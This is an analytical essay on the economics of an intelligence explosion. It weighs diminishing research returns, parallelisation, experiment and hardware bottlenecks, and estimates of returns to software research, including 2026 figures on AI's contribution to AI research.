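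In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, at an accelerating rate. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish are soon gone. Replacing human researchers with AI is like sending a better angler to the same pond, because the easy discoveries have already been made. Thorstad accepts that this may matter little for research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. Over many rounds of self-improvement, though, even a mild decline in research productivity would compound into a large one.

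He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In a survey he cites, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. This evidence depends on the unit of measurement, as the chip data did. Chess ratings are roughly logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds.

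The sceptical argument is weakest in the move from its third step to its fifth. Under the idea production function, steady growth in research effort produces steady progress, which is roughly what happened in the United States, and faster growth in effort produces faster progress. Chollet himself allowed that an AI might do better than linear progress if its computing resources grew fast enough.

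### How much effort a century of progress would take

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) base their argument on how fast research effort could grow. They measure AI research effort as the number of human researchers who could make the same contribution. Each year, they estimate, the same hardware can run about ten times as many copies of a model of given ability, and the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold, so AI research effort grows 25-fold. Once it matched human research effort, total effort would grow at nearly the same pace.

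MacAskill and Moorhouse call this 600 times faster than the growth in human researchers, because 2,400 per cent is 600 times 4 per cent. In the continuously compounded rates that the idea production function uses, it is about 80 times faster. Their argument doesn't require AI to become far more intelligent than people, since they count only additional copies of human-level researchers. Thorstad's doubts about the growth of intelligence therefore barely weaken it.

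Suppose technology grows by 15 per cent a year for ten years, instead of 1.5 per cent. It ends up 4.5 times as advanced, which would have taken a century at the old rate. To raise growth tenfold at once, research effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/λ). To hold growth at 15 per cent as ideas get harder to find, effort then has to rise by β × 15 per cent ÷ λ each year. Over the ten years:

final effort ÷ initial effort = 10^(1/λ) × e^(1.5 × β/λ)

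With β at 3.4 and λ at 1, effort jumps tenfold and then grows by 51 per cent a year, or 164-fold over the decade, so it ends 1,640 times as high as it began.

| Assumption | β | λ | Initial jump in effort | Effort after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duplicated research | 3.4 | 1 | 10-fold | 1,640-fold |
| Some duplication, the same for people and AI | 2.55 | 0.75 | 22-fold | 3,500-fold |
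| More duplication, the same for people and AI | 1.7 | 0.5 | 100-fold | 16,000-fold |
| Duplication among AI researchers only | 3.4 | 0.5 | 100-fold | 2.7 million-fold |

β falls along with λ in the second and third rows because past growth reveals only the ratio of the two. If research effort had to grow by 5.1 per cent a year to sustain 1.5 per cent growth in technology, β/λ is 3.4. Someone who thinks that human researchers duplicated much of each other's work has to blame less of the past decline on harder ideas. The figure of 2.7 million applies only if human researchers hardly duplicated each other's work and AI researchers do so heavily.

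MacAskill and Moorhouse use a λ of 0.75, a β of 2.4 and slightly slower initial growth, and get an increase of at least 600-fold, which they later round up to 1,000. In their conservative scenario, the computing power used to train models stops growing and AI does not speed up its own development. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year after matching human effort, or about ten million-fold in a decade. Every requirement in the table is below ten million-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that this growth would bring more than 300 years of progress.

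More recently, Genewein and colleagues estimated that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload by a factor of at least four each year, or about a million over ten years, even if investment stops growing. That would meet every requirement in the table except the last. But they added that more advanced systems may each need much more computing power, and that companies may use much of the extra capacity to develop AI instead of running it.

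It is reasonable to question whether such trends will last. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that extrapolated population growth to an infinite number of people by 2026. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal production in the 1900s and expected progress to become practically vertical by 2025. Genewein and colleagues also expect that frictions would eventually bend any explosive growth into an S-shaped curve, but they say the point at which this would happen is unknown.

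The number of AI researchers has to keep growing for the acceleration to last. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares improvements in AI efficiency to population growth, because they let the same computers run more researchers. Without these improvements, a fixed stock of computers runs a fixed number of AI researchers, and their progress slows as a fixed human workforce's would. How long efficiency can keep improving depends partly on whether AI research gets harder.

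### More copies or faster thinking

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the parallelisation parameter λ is closer to 1 for AI researchers than for people. As human research expands, it takes in less able recruits, while the millionth copy of an AI system is as able as the first.

Near-identical copies may also think alike, which would lower λ. Copies would overlap even if each picked at random from 1,000 promising approaches to a problem. A hundred copies would try about 95 different approaches, 1,000 copies about 632, and 10,000 copies practically all of them. That implies a λ of about 0.8 when going from 100 to 1,000 copies, but only 0.2 from 1,000 to 10,000. Copies with the same preferences would start to overlap even sooner.

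A central list of what each copy is trying would prevent most of this waste, and AI systems run by one company could share one more easily than rival laboratories can. Developers could also train the copies differently. But coordination stops helping once there are more copies than approaches worth trying.

λ may therefore shrink as the number of researchers grows, and MacAskill and Moorhouse examine this possibility in a note. They replace S^λ with the logarithm of S, so that every tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to growth, and they set λ to 0.75 at today's level of effort. A ten million-fold increase then raises growth from 1.5 to 19.6 per cent a year, even if ideas never get harder to find. With λ fixed at 0.75, the same increase would multiply growth about 180,000-fold. They concede that their conclusion no longer looks clear on this assumption, particularly once ideas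 do get harder to find.

The most serious problem with the required-effort calculation is that it extrapolates far beyond the growth we have observed. American research effort grew 23-fold between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century. Nobody has seen what happens when it grows a thousandfold in ten years, and two formulas that fit the past equally well give completely different predictions for that case.

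Developers can also use extra computing power to make each AI researcher think faster. If N researchers work v times as fast as before, growth is proportional to v × N^λ. Making them ten times as fast raises growth tenfold whatever λ is, while using ten times as many researchers raises it only 3.2-fold if λ is 0.5. A fast researcher can use the result of one step in the next, whereas researchers working side by side often have to start before the others have finished.

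Thinking faster helps less when research involves waiting. If a scientist spends six months of a year-long project thinking and six months waiting for an experiment, thinking ten times as fast shortens the project to 6.6 months, and no further speedup in thinking can bring it below six. Extra researchers could run other experiments during the wait.

### Which causes of the decline would remain

AI researchers would avoid some causes of falling research productivity. Developers can copy a trained model, and Thorstad grants that AI would handle the burden of knowledge much better than people. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that one system could master many fields and connect them, which human specialists can do only in teams.

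Average ability would also stop falling as research expands. Corrected for falling ability, β is about 2.5 in the data of Bloom and his co-authors and about 1 in Ekerdt and Wu's. With λ at 1, a century of progress in a decade would then take a 425-fold increase in effort on the first estimate or a 45-fold increase on the second, instead of 1,640-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the same effect as a reason for a higher λ, so a forecast that both lowers β and raises λ for this reason would count it twice.

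AI researchers would still use up the easier ideas first, though an AI that could dismiss bad ideas without testing them would waste less effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this depletion would continue and include it in their calculation through β. They agree with Thorstad that AI researchers would meet diminishing returns, but disagree about whether research effort could grow fast enough, for long enough, to more than offset them.

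### Experiments, equipment and other weak links

Research also needs experiments and equipment, which extra thinking can't fully replace. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for such limits by splitting research effort into two inputs:

growth rate of A = α · (C^γ · P^(1−γ))^λ · A^(−β)

- C is cognitive labour, by people or AI.
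- P is physical labour and equipment.
- γ (gamma) is the weight on cognitive labour. They set it at 0.7, roughly the share of American research spending that goes to labour.

If P stays fixed, cognitive labour has to grow about 39,000-fold, rather than 1,640-fold, to have the same effect. That is still far less than ten million-fold. But this formula assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. If thinking and equipment are strong complements, a shortage of equipment caps research output no matter how much thinking is added.

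Most of the economic work on automated research considers this second case. Bazzichi and colleagues summarise a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which found that AI could in principle make growth accelerate without limit by replacing people in the search for ideas. In practice, sectors that are hard to improve would hold growth back. Charles Jones calls such obstacles "weak links" in his recent work. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), he and Christopher Tonetti have shown that automation brings explosive growth only once every weak link is gone.

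If AI made 90 per cent of research instantaneous and left the other 10 per cent unchanged, research would become at most ten times as fast. Thorstad applies the same arithmetic to the parts of an algorithm. François Chollet similarly argues in an AI Podcast interview that when one part of a self-improving system gets better, another becomes the bottleneck.

The table shows how much a limit of this kind would matter if effective research effort reached the limit at once and then stayed there. β is 3.4, λ is 1 and technology initially grows by 1.5 per cent a year. The 27-fold limit comes from the estimates by Growiec and his co-authors for unlimited researchers with a fixed stock of equipment.

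| Limit on effective research effort | Progress in the first ten years, in years at the old rate | Progress in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 35 | 12 |
| 27-fold | 53 | 13 |
| 100-fold | 77 | 13 |

Even a severe bottleneck would thus allow several decades' worth of progress in the first ten years, though it could rule out endless acceleration. After that, progress would slow almost to its old pace, because a constant amount of research would face ever harder problems.

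*Some Simple Economics of AGI* identifies human verification as the last weak link and argues that it would prevent a singularity even if AI did 99 per cent of the work. If the remaining 1 per cent took as long as before, research could still become 100 times as fast, as the last row of the table shows. The mathematicians who have to check and understand OpenAI's manuscripts already face a small version of this verification problem.

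MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that abundant thinking would make experiments more productive. AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing one experiment and analysing its data, or could replace it with a simulation. People could move from desk research to laboratory work, and robots could take over that work later. This reply is strongest where scientists understand the basic laws well enough to simulate experiments. Drug research shows its limits, because companies tested vastly more compounds but didn't find more drugs when the tests were poor at predicting effects in patients.

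MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that total progress depends on the average across fields, so fast progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress in medicine. But an industry that becomes much more productive often shrinks as a share of the economy. Farming now accounts for less than 1 per cent of American GDP, so even a very large improvement in farming would add little to growth. They acknowledge this complication in a note.

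A better answer to the weak-link argument is that AI may remove the weak links. Bazzichi and colleagues describe a 2026 model by Davidson and others in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls the conditions for explosive growth in Davidson's work demanding.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes when human work would remain necessary. The paradox in its title is that machines struggle with many physical tasks that people find easy. If computing power is limited, people may keep some of these tasks because automating them costs too much. If computing power grows without limit, people keep a role only if machines can't do some essential physical task at any cost. Most laboratory work seems unlikely to meet that condition, but people could still do it for many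 years because robots are expensive.

### From discoveries to growth

Discoveries raise productivity only when firms put them to use. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, a post by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, uses findings by Fort and her co-authors to argue that AI researchers might not bring an economic boom. If firms get as many ideas per research dollar as ever, and ideas still help the firms that own them, a shortage of ideas can't explain slow growth. EIG suspects that new ideas spread too slowly from leading firms to others, that an ageing population starts fewer companies, and that large incumbents use political connections to keep rivals out.

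This argument changes the sceptical case more than it strengthens it. If Fort and her co-authors are right, ideas may not be getting harder for AI researchers to find, so a sceptic can't rely fully on both their results and the decline measured by Bloom and his co-authors. Their results also don't show that growth has a ceiling. Many more useful ideas could outweigh the common trend that pulled firms' growth down, unless that trend reflects a limit on how quickly other firms can adopt new ideas. EIG itself accepts that ideas from AI could raise growth.

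Rules and schedules also slow adoption. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that, despite the emergency, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after its trial results were announced. They argue that fixed delays of a few years would postpone, but not prevent, a century's worth of progress in a decade. That holds if every discovery waits the same length of time. But if regulators and firms can handle only a limited number of new products a year, the queue gets longer as research speeds up, and growth depends on how fast they can clear it.

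## Is AI research itself getting harder, and can AI keep up with it?

AI systems might one day do research in every field, but only their discoveries in AI research would directly increase the number of AI systems doing research. More efficient software lets the same computers run more copies of a system, and those copies can look for further improvements. If each improvement takes more work than the last, progress speeds up only when the supply of these systems grows faster than the work each improvement takes.

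In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that diminishing returns or a shortage of some other input could prevent such an explosion, even after AI had taken over all of the research.

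### When the loop speeds up

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that A doubles when a system needs half as much computing power to do the same work. Suppose that AI does all the research on AI software and that the stock of computers stays fixed. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers, so research effort S is proportional to A. Replacing S with A in the idea production function gives:

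growth rate of A = α · A^(−β) · A^λ = α · A^(λ−β)

Better software makes the next improvement harder to find, which lowers growth through β, but it also supplies more researchers, which raises growth through λ. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller.

Economists usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to software research. This is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Growth speeds up if r is above 1, so AI research can get harder (β above zero) and still accelerate.

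Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles, so the same computer can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second takes only three papers and the third 4.5, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. Research gets harder in both cases, but in the second the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

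The table shows what different values of r imply if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month. Eth and Davidson suggest that a doubling would take roughly a month or two when AI first does all the research, compared with about six months when they wrote.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Software efficiency after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 13 times the starting level |
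| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 46 times |
| 1 | the same | 4,100 times |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times | grows without limit within 5.6 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times | grows without limit within 2.7 months |

The last two rows cannot describe a real system for long, because there is a limit to what software can achieve on a fixed set of computers. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall to zero as software approaches that limit, but they see no reason why the limit should be only slightly above human ability. Progress can also come in a burst when r is below 1. At an r of 0.7, efficiency rises 46-fold in the first year and another fourfold in the second.

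A lower λ slows these changes without reversing them. When r is 0.7 and λ is 0.5, each doubling takes 16 per cent longer than the last, instead of 35 per cent.

The value of r depends on the unit of measurement, as β did for chips and crops. But for r, the loop determines the right unit, because A has to measure how much research labour a given computer can supply. Most of the available data measure something slightly different, such as the computing power needed to train a system rather than to run it.

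### Estimates from chess and other software

Before AI does the research, economists can estimate r by comparing past software progress with the human effort behind it. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) had their best data for Stockfish, a free chess program. They measured progress by converting its gains in playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into savings in computing power, and research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day on a shared network.

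The estimate of r for Stockfish is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value slightly above 1 remains possible. Stockfish did become harder to improve, as each doubling of its efficiency cut the percentage progress from a given amount of testing by 28 per cent (β = 0.48). Doubling the amount of testing raised the rate of progress by only 31 per cent (λ = 0.39).

A simpler method divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. For Stockfish, efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and effort by 23 per cent, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate. This method works only when a field has settled into steady growth. Tests also use computing power, so the chess figure may reflect the return to running experiments more than the return to extra thinking.

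For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had data only on the average rate of progress. They measured effort by counting the authors who published on each subject.

| Field | Period | r | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 2013–2024 | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
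| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

The chess range is calculated from the standard error. The range for SAT solvers is the only one that lies entirely above 1. All the ranges also assume that the equation fits each field, and this can't be tested with a single growth rate.

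In the same paper, Erdil and colleagues test the equation on Bloom and colleagues' data for the US economy and get an r of about 0.25. But research effort and productivity rose so steadily together that the 66 years of data contain about as much information on β and λ separately as three independent observations. They could not rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity. Using the national figure for β therefore requires assuming, on other grounds, that research drives growth.

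*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) adds estimates for language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. Measuring effort by the number of published papers gives a higher r than for computer vision, with the whole 90 per cent range above 1. A second estimate measures effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. Weighting computing at two thirds gives an r of just under 1.

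Neither measure captures all the relevant research. For example, language models use residual connections, an idea that came largely from computer vision. OpenAI also learns from university research, which has probably expanded more slowly than OpenAI. Including that research would lower the measured growth in total effort and raise r.

Eth and Davidson start from the computer vision estimate of r = 1.4 and adjust it upwards. They think r could be up to twice as high because better training methods combine with other improvements, such as software that lets a trained model produce text faster. Systems also gain new abilities that efficiency figures miss, which might double r again. They settle on a range of about 1 to 4. Both adjustments are plausible in direction, but their sizes are guesses, and without them the evidence is about evenly balanced around 1.

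### Why estimates of software progress differ

The growth rate of software efficiency is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates for language models, and Genewein and colleagues report another, from a December 2025 paper by Anson Ho and others. The last column shows the value of r that each estimate implies if research effort triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume.

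| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to double | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 20 months | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 8 months | 1.0 |
| All of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 7 months | 1.1 |
| Results on many tests, December 2025 estimate | 6-fold | 5 months | 1.6 |
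| All of training, February 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 4 months | 2.1 |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Some cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out improvements in the later stages, when developers train the model to follow instructions, solve problems and use tools. These later stages have become more important.

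Researchers also have to infer software progress. They work out how much a model should have improved from extra computing power alone and credit the rest to software, much as economists calculate total factor productivity. Any error in the computing figures therefore affects the software estimate, and companies have published little about the computing power behind their models since 2024.

Hans Gundlach and others found that many improvements help large models much more than small ones, which explains the first two rows of the table. Some of what looks like software progress may therefore depend on growing computing power. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better software helps only up to a limit set by the size of the training run, so on fixed hardware new ideas would eventually stop helping.

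They also offer a more hopeful interpretation. Companies may have looked for methods that suit ever larger models because they expected their computing power to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they might look for other methods and find them.

Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data. Removing poor text from training data may help only once, but AI systems might be able to keep producing new practice problems.

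### Whether experiments need more computers

Past estimates of r come from years in which AI companies' computing power grew several-fold a year. AI researchers use much of that computing power to test ideas, so some of the progress credited to the researchers may have come from more and larger experiments. A software feedback loop on fixed hardware would not have that growth in computing power.

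Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter. They suppose that research effort combines computing power K and labour L in the form K^ε · L^(1−ε), where ε (epsilon) is computing's share of research spending. If K is fixed and L grows in proportion to A, progress speeds up only if:

(1 − ε) · r > 1

They estimate that ε is about two thirds at OpenAI, so r would have to exceed 3. All of their own estimates of r are below that, including the one for language models.

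Under this formula, enough labour can still make up for any shortage of computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, also allow for cases where it can't. Their conditions for an intelligence explosion depend on how easily computing power and labour can replace each other (the elasticity of substitution).

| Elasticity of substitution | When progress speeds up on fixed hardware |
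|---|---|
| above 1 | r is above 1 |
| exactly 1 | r multiplied by labour's weight is above 1 |
| below 1 | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find |

The last condition is very hard to meet. If β were negative, a fixed number of human researchers could already produce accelerating progress, but no AI field has clearly shown this.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek responded as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily replace people with computers should respond by buying much more computing power per employee. These companies did so between 2014 and 2024, which gives an estimated elasticity of 2.58. If this estimate is right, AI researchers could make up for a lack of computing power.

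But AI models also grew enormously over those years. If an experiment has to be nearly as large as the best current model, each one became more expensive even as computing power became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu measure computing power by the number of such experiments a company can run, they estimate an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

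The data are too weak to decide between the two results. There are only 27 yearly observations, and the companies did not publish how much computing power they used for research. Whitfill and Wu assume that each company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three.

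The higher estimate also depends on how computing prices are calculated, falling from 2.58 to 0.89 in a check that uses a different method. Whitfill and Wu call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, though the gap is small enough that chance could explain it.

The disagreement is largely about how big an experiment has to be. With more efficient software, training a model of a given ability takes less computing power, so a fixed set of computers can run more experiments. Eth and Davidson imagine an efficiency gain that lets every researcher train a model as good as GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, on a laptop. But if developers use the same gain to build a better leading model that still takes the whole data centre to train, an experiment at that scale takes as much computing power as before.

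Small experiments would be enough if their results reliably carried over to large models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers might also catch mistakes before running an experiment and stop it as soon as the answer was clear. They could work on improvements that need little computing power, such as better instructions and tools for existing models. It is uncertain how much these methods would help, since an idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one.

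Training takes time as well as computing power. AI cannot improve itself every few days if each new generation needs several months of training. Eth and Davidson argue that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. A 30-fold gain, for example, could make training three times as fast and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an acceleration but not prevent it.

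Allowing for fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lower their range for r from 1–4 to about 0.5–2. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess that such an explosion has about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten. Forecasters who answered a different question were more cautious. In an August 2025 survey by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, the experts' median estimate was a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines hardware and software, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong records gave 8 per cent.

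### AI's contribution to AI research in 2026

By 2026, AI systems were doing some AI research themselves, so the loop no longer had to be estimated entirely from human research. Most of the figures come from the companies that build the systems, and Cunningham and colleagues bring many of them together:

- Anthropic's staff estimated that its Claude models made them about four times as productive, according to the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.
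- Anthropic also reported that the lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- In Anthropic's own comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.
- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI programmers had grown 100-fold in six months.
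- Technical workers in a METR survey estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

None of these figures measures the effect of AI on the pace of discovery. People are poor judges of how much a tool helps them, and writing more code doesn't necessarily speed up research. OpenAI's share must have started at 1 per cent or less to grow 100-fold, so it could still be a small part of the company's research. An earlier study by Joel Becker and others, which measured programmers' work directly, found that the AI tools of early 2025 made them less productive.

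In companies' tests, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise a piece of software, but often fail at complex debugging, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold figure to test whether the loop could already sustain itself. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Past models gained about 4.5 points for each doubling of computing power, and they assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. If r is 1, a 4.5-point gain has to double research effort to keep progress from slowing, which is about 15 per cent more effort per point.

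Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If Anthropic's researchers have since become four times as productive, each point added about 9 per cent to their productivity. Doubling software efficiency would then raise research effort by about half, but research effort would have to double for the loop to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, although it appears to be getting stronger.

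The fourfold figure is probably too high. Even if it is right, it applies only to human labour, and salaries made up only about a third of the cost of developing leading models, according to a 2024 estimate. If labour has a weight of one third in research, quadrupling it raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 per cent for each point.

But the 15 per cent threshold is also uncertain, because it assumes that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year. If efficiency improved sixfold with the same growth in effort, the threshold would be about 9 per cent, almost exactly what Anthropic's figure implies. A tenfold improvement would put it at 7 per cent, and a 2.5-fold improvement at 18 per cent. The threshold also comes from dividing two growth rates, the shortcut that gave a misleading answer for chess. The conclusion is therefore safer if we account for labour's limited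 share of research, since 3 per cent is below all of these thresholds.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress while companies keep adding people and computers. In the simplest version of the model, with r at 1, software would eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast at 9 per cent as it would from those additions alone, and about 1.2 times as fast at 3 per cent. Neither speedup would last if companies stopped adding people and computers.

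Averages since early 2025 may also hide a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to help researchers more as models improve, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped them far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If so, the loop could cross the threshold even though its strength has averaged well below that level.

Crossing the threshold would not guarantee lasting acceleration. The parts of the software that AI improves least could limit overall progress, and some parts have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates and then slows as the easy gains run out.

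AI may also improve more at research that computers can check automatically than it does elsewhere. It is easy to verify that a program runs faster, but judging whether a new research direction is worth pursuing can take years. Progress in software efficiency could then accelerate while abilities that matter to the wider economy improve more slowly.

The supply of hardware will probably grow too. Better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. This second loop could support acceleration even if the software loop is too weak on its own. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months, and AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. The hardware loop is slower than the software loop because companies have to raise money and build data centres. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three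 months of 2026.
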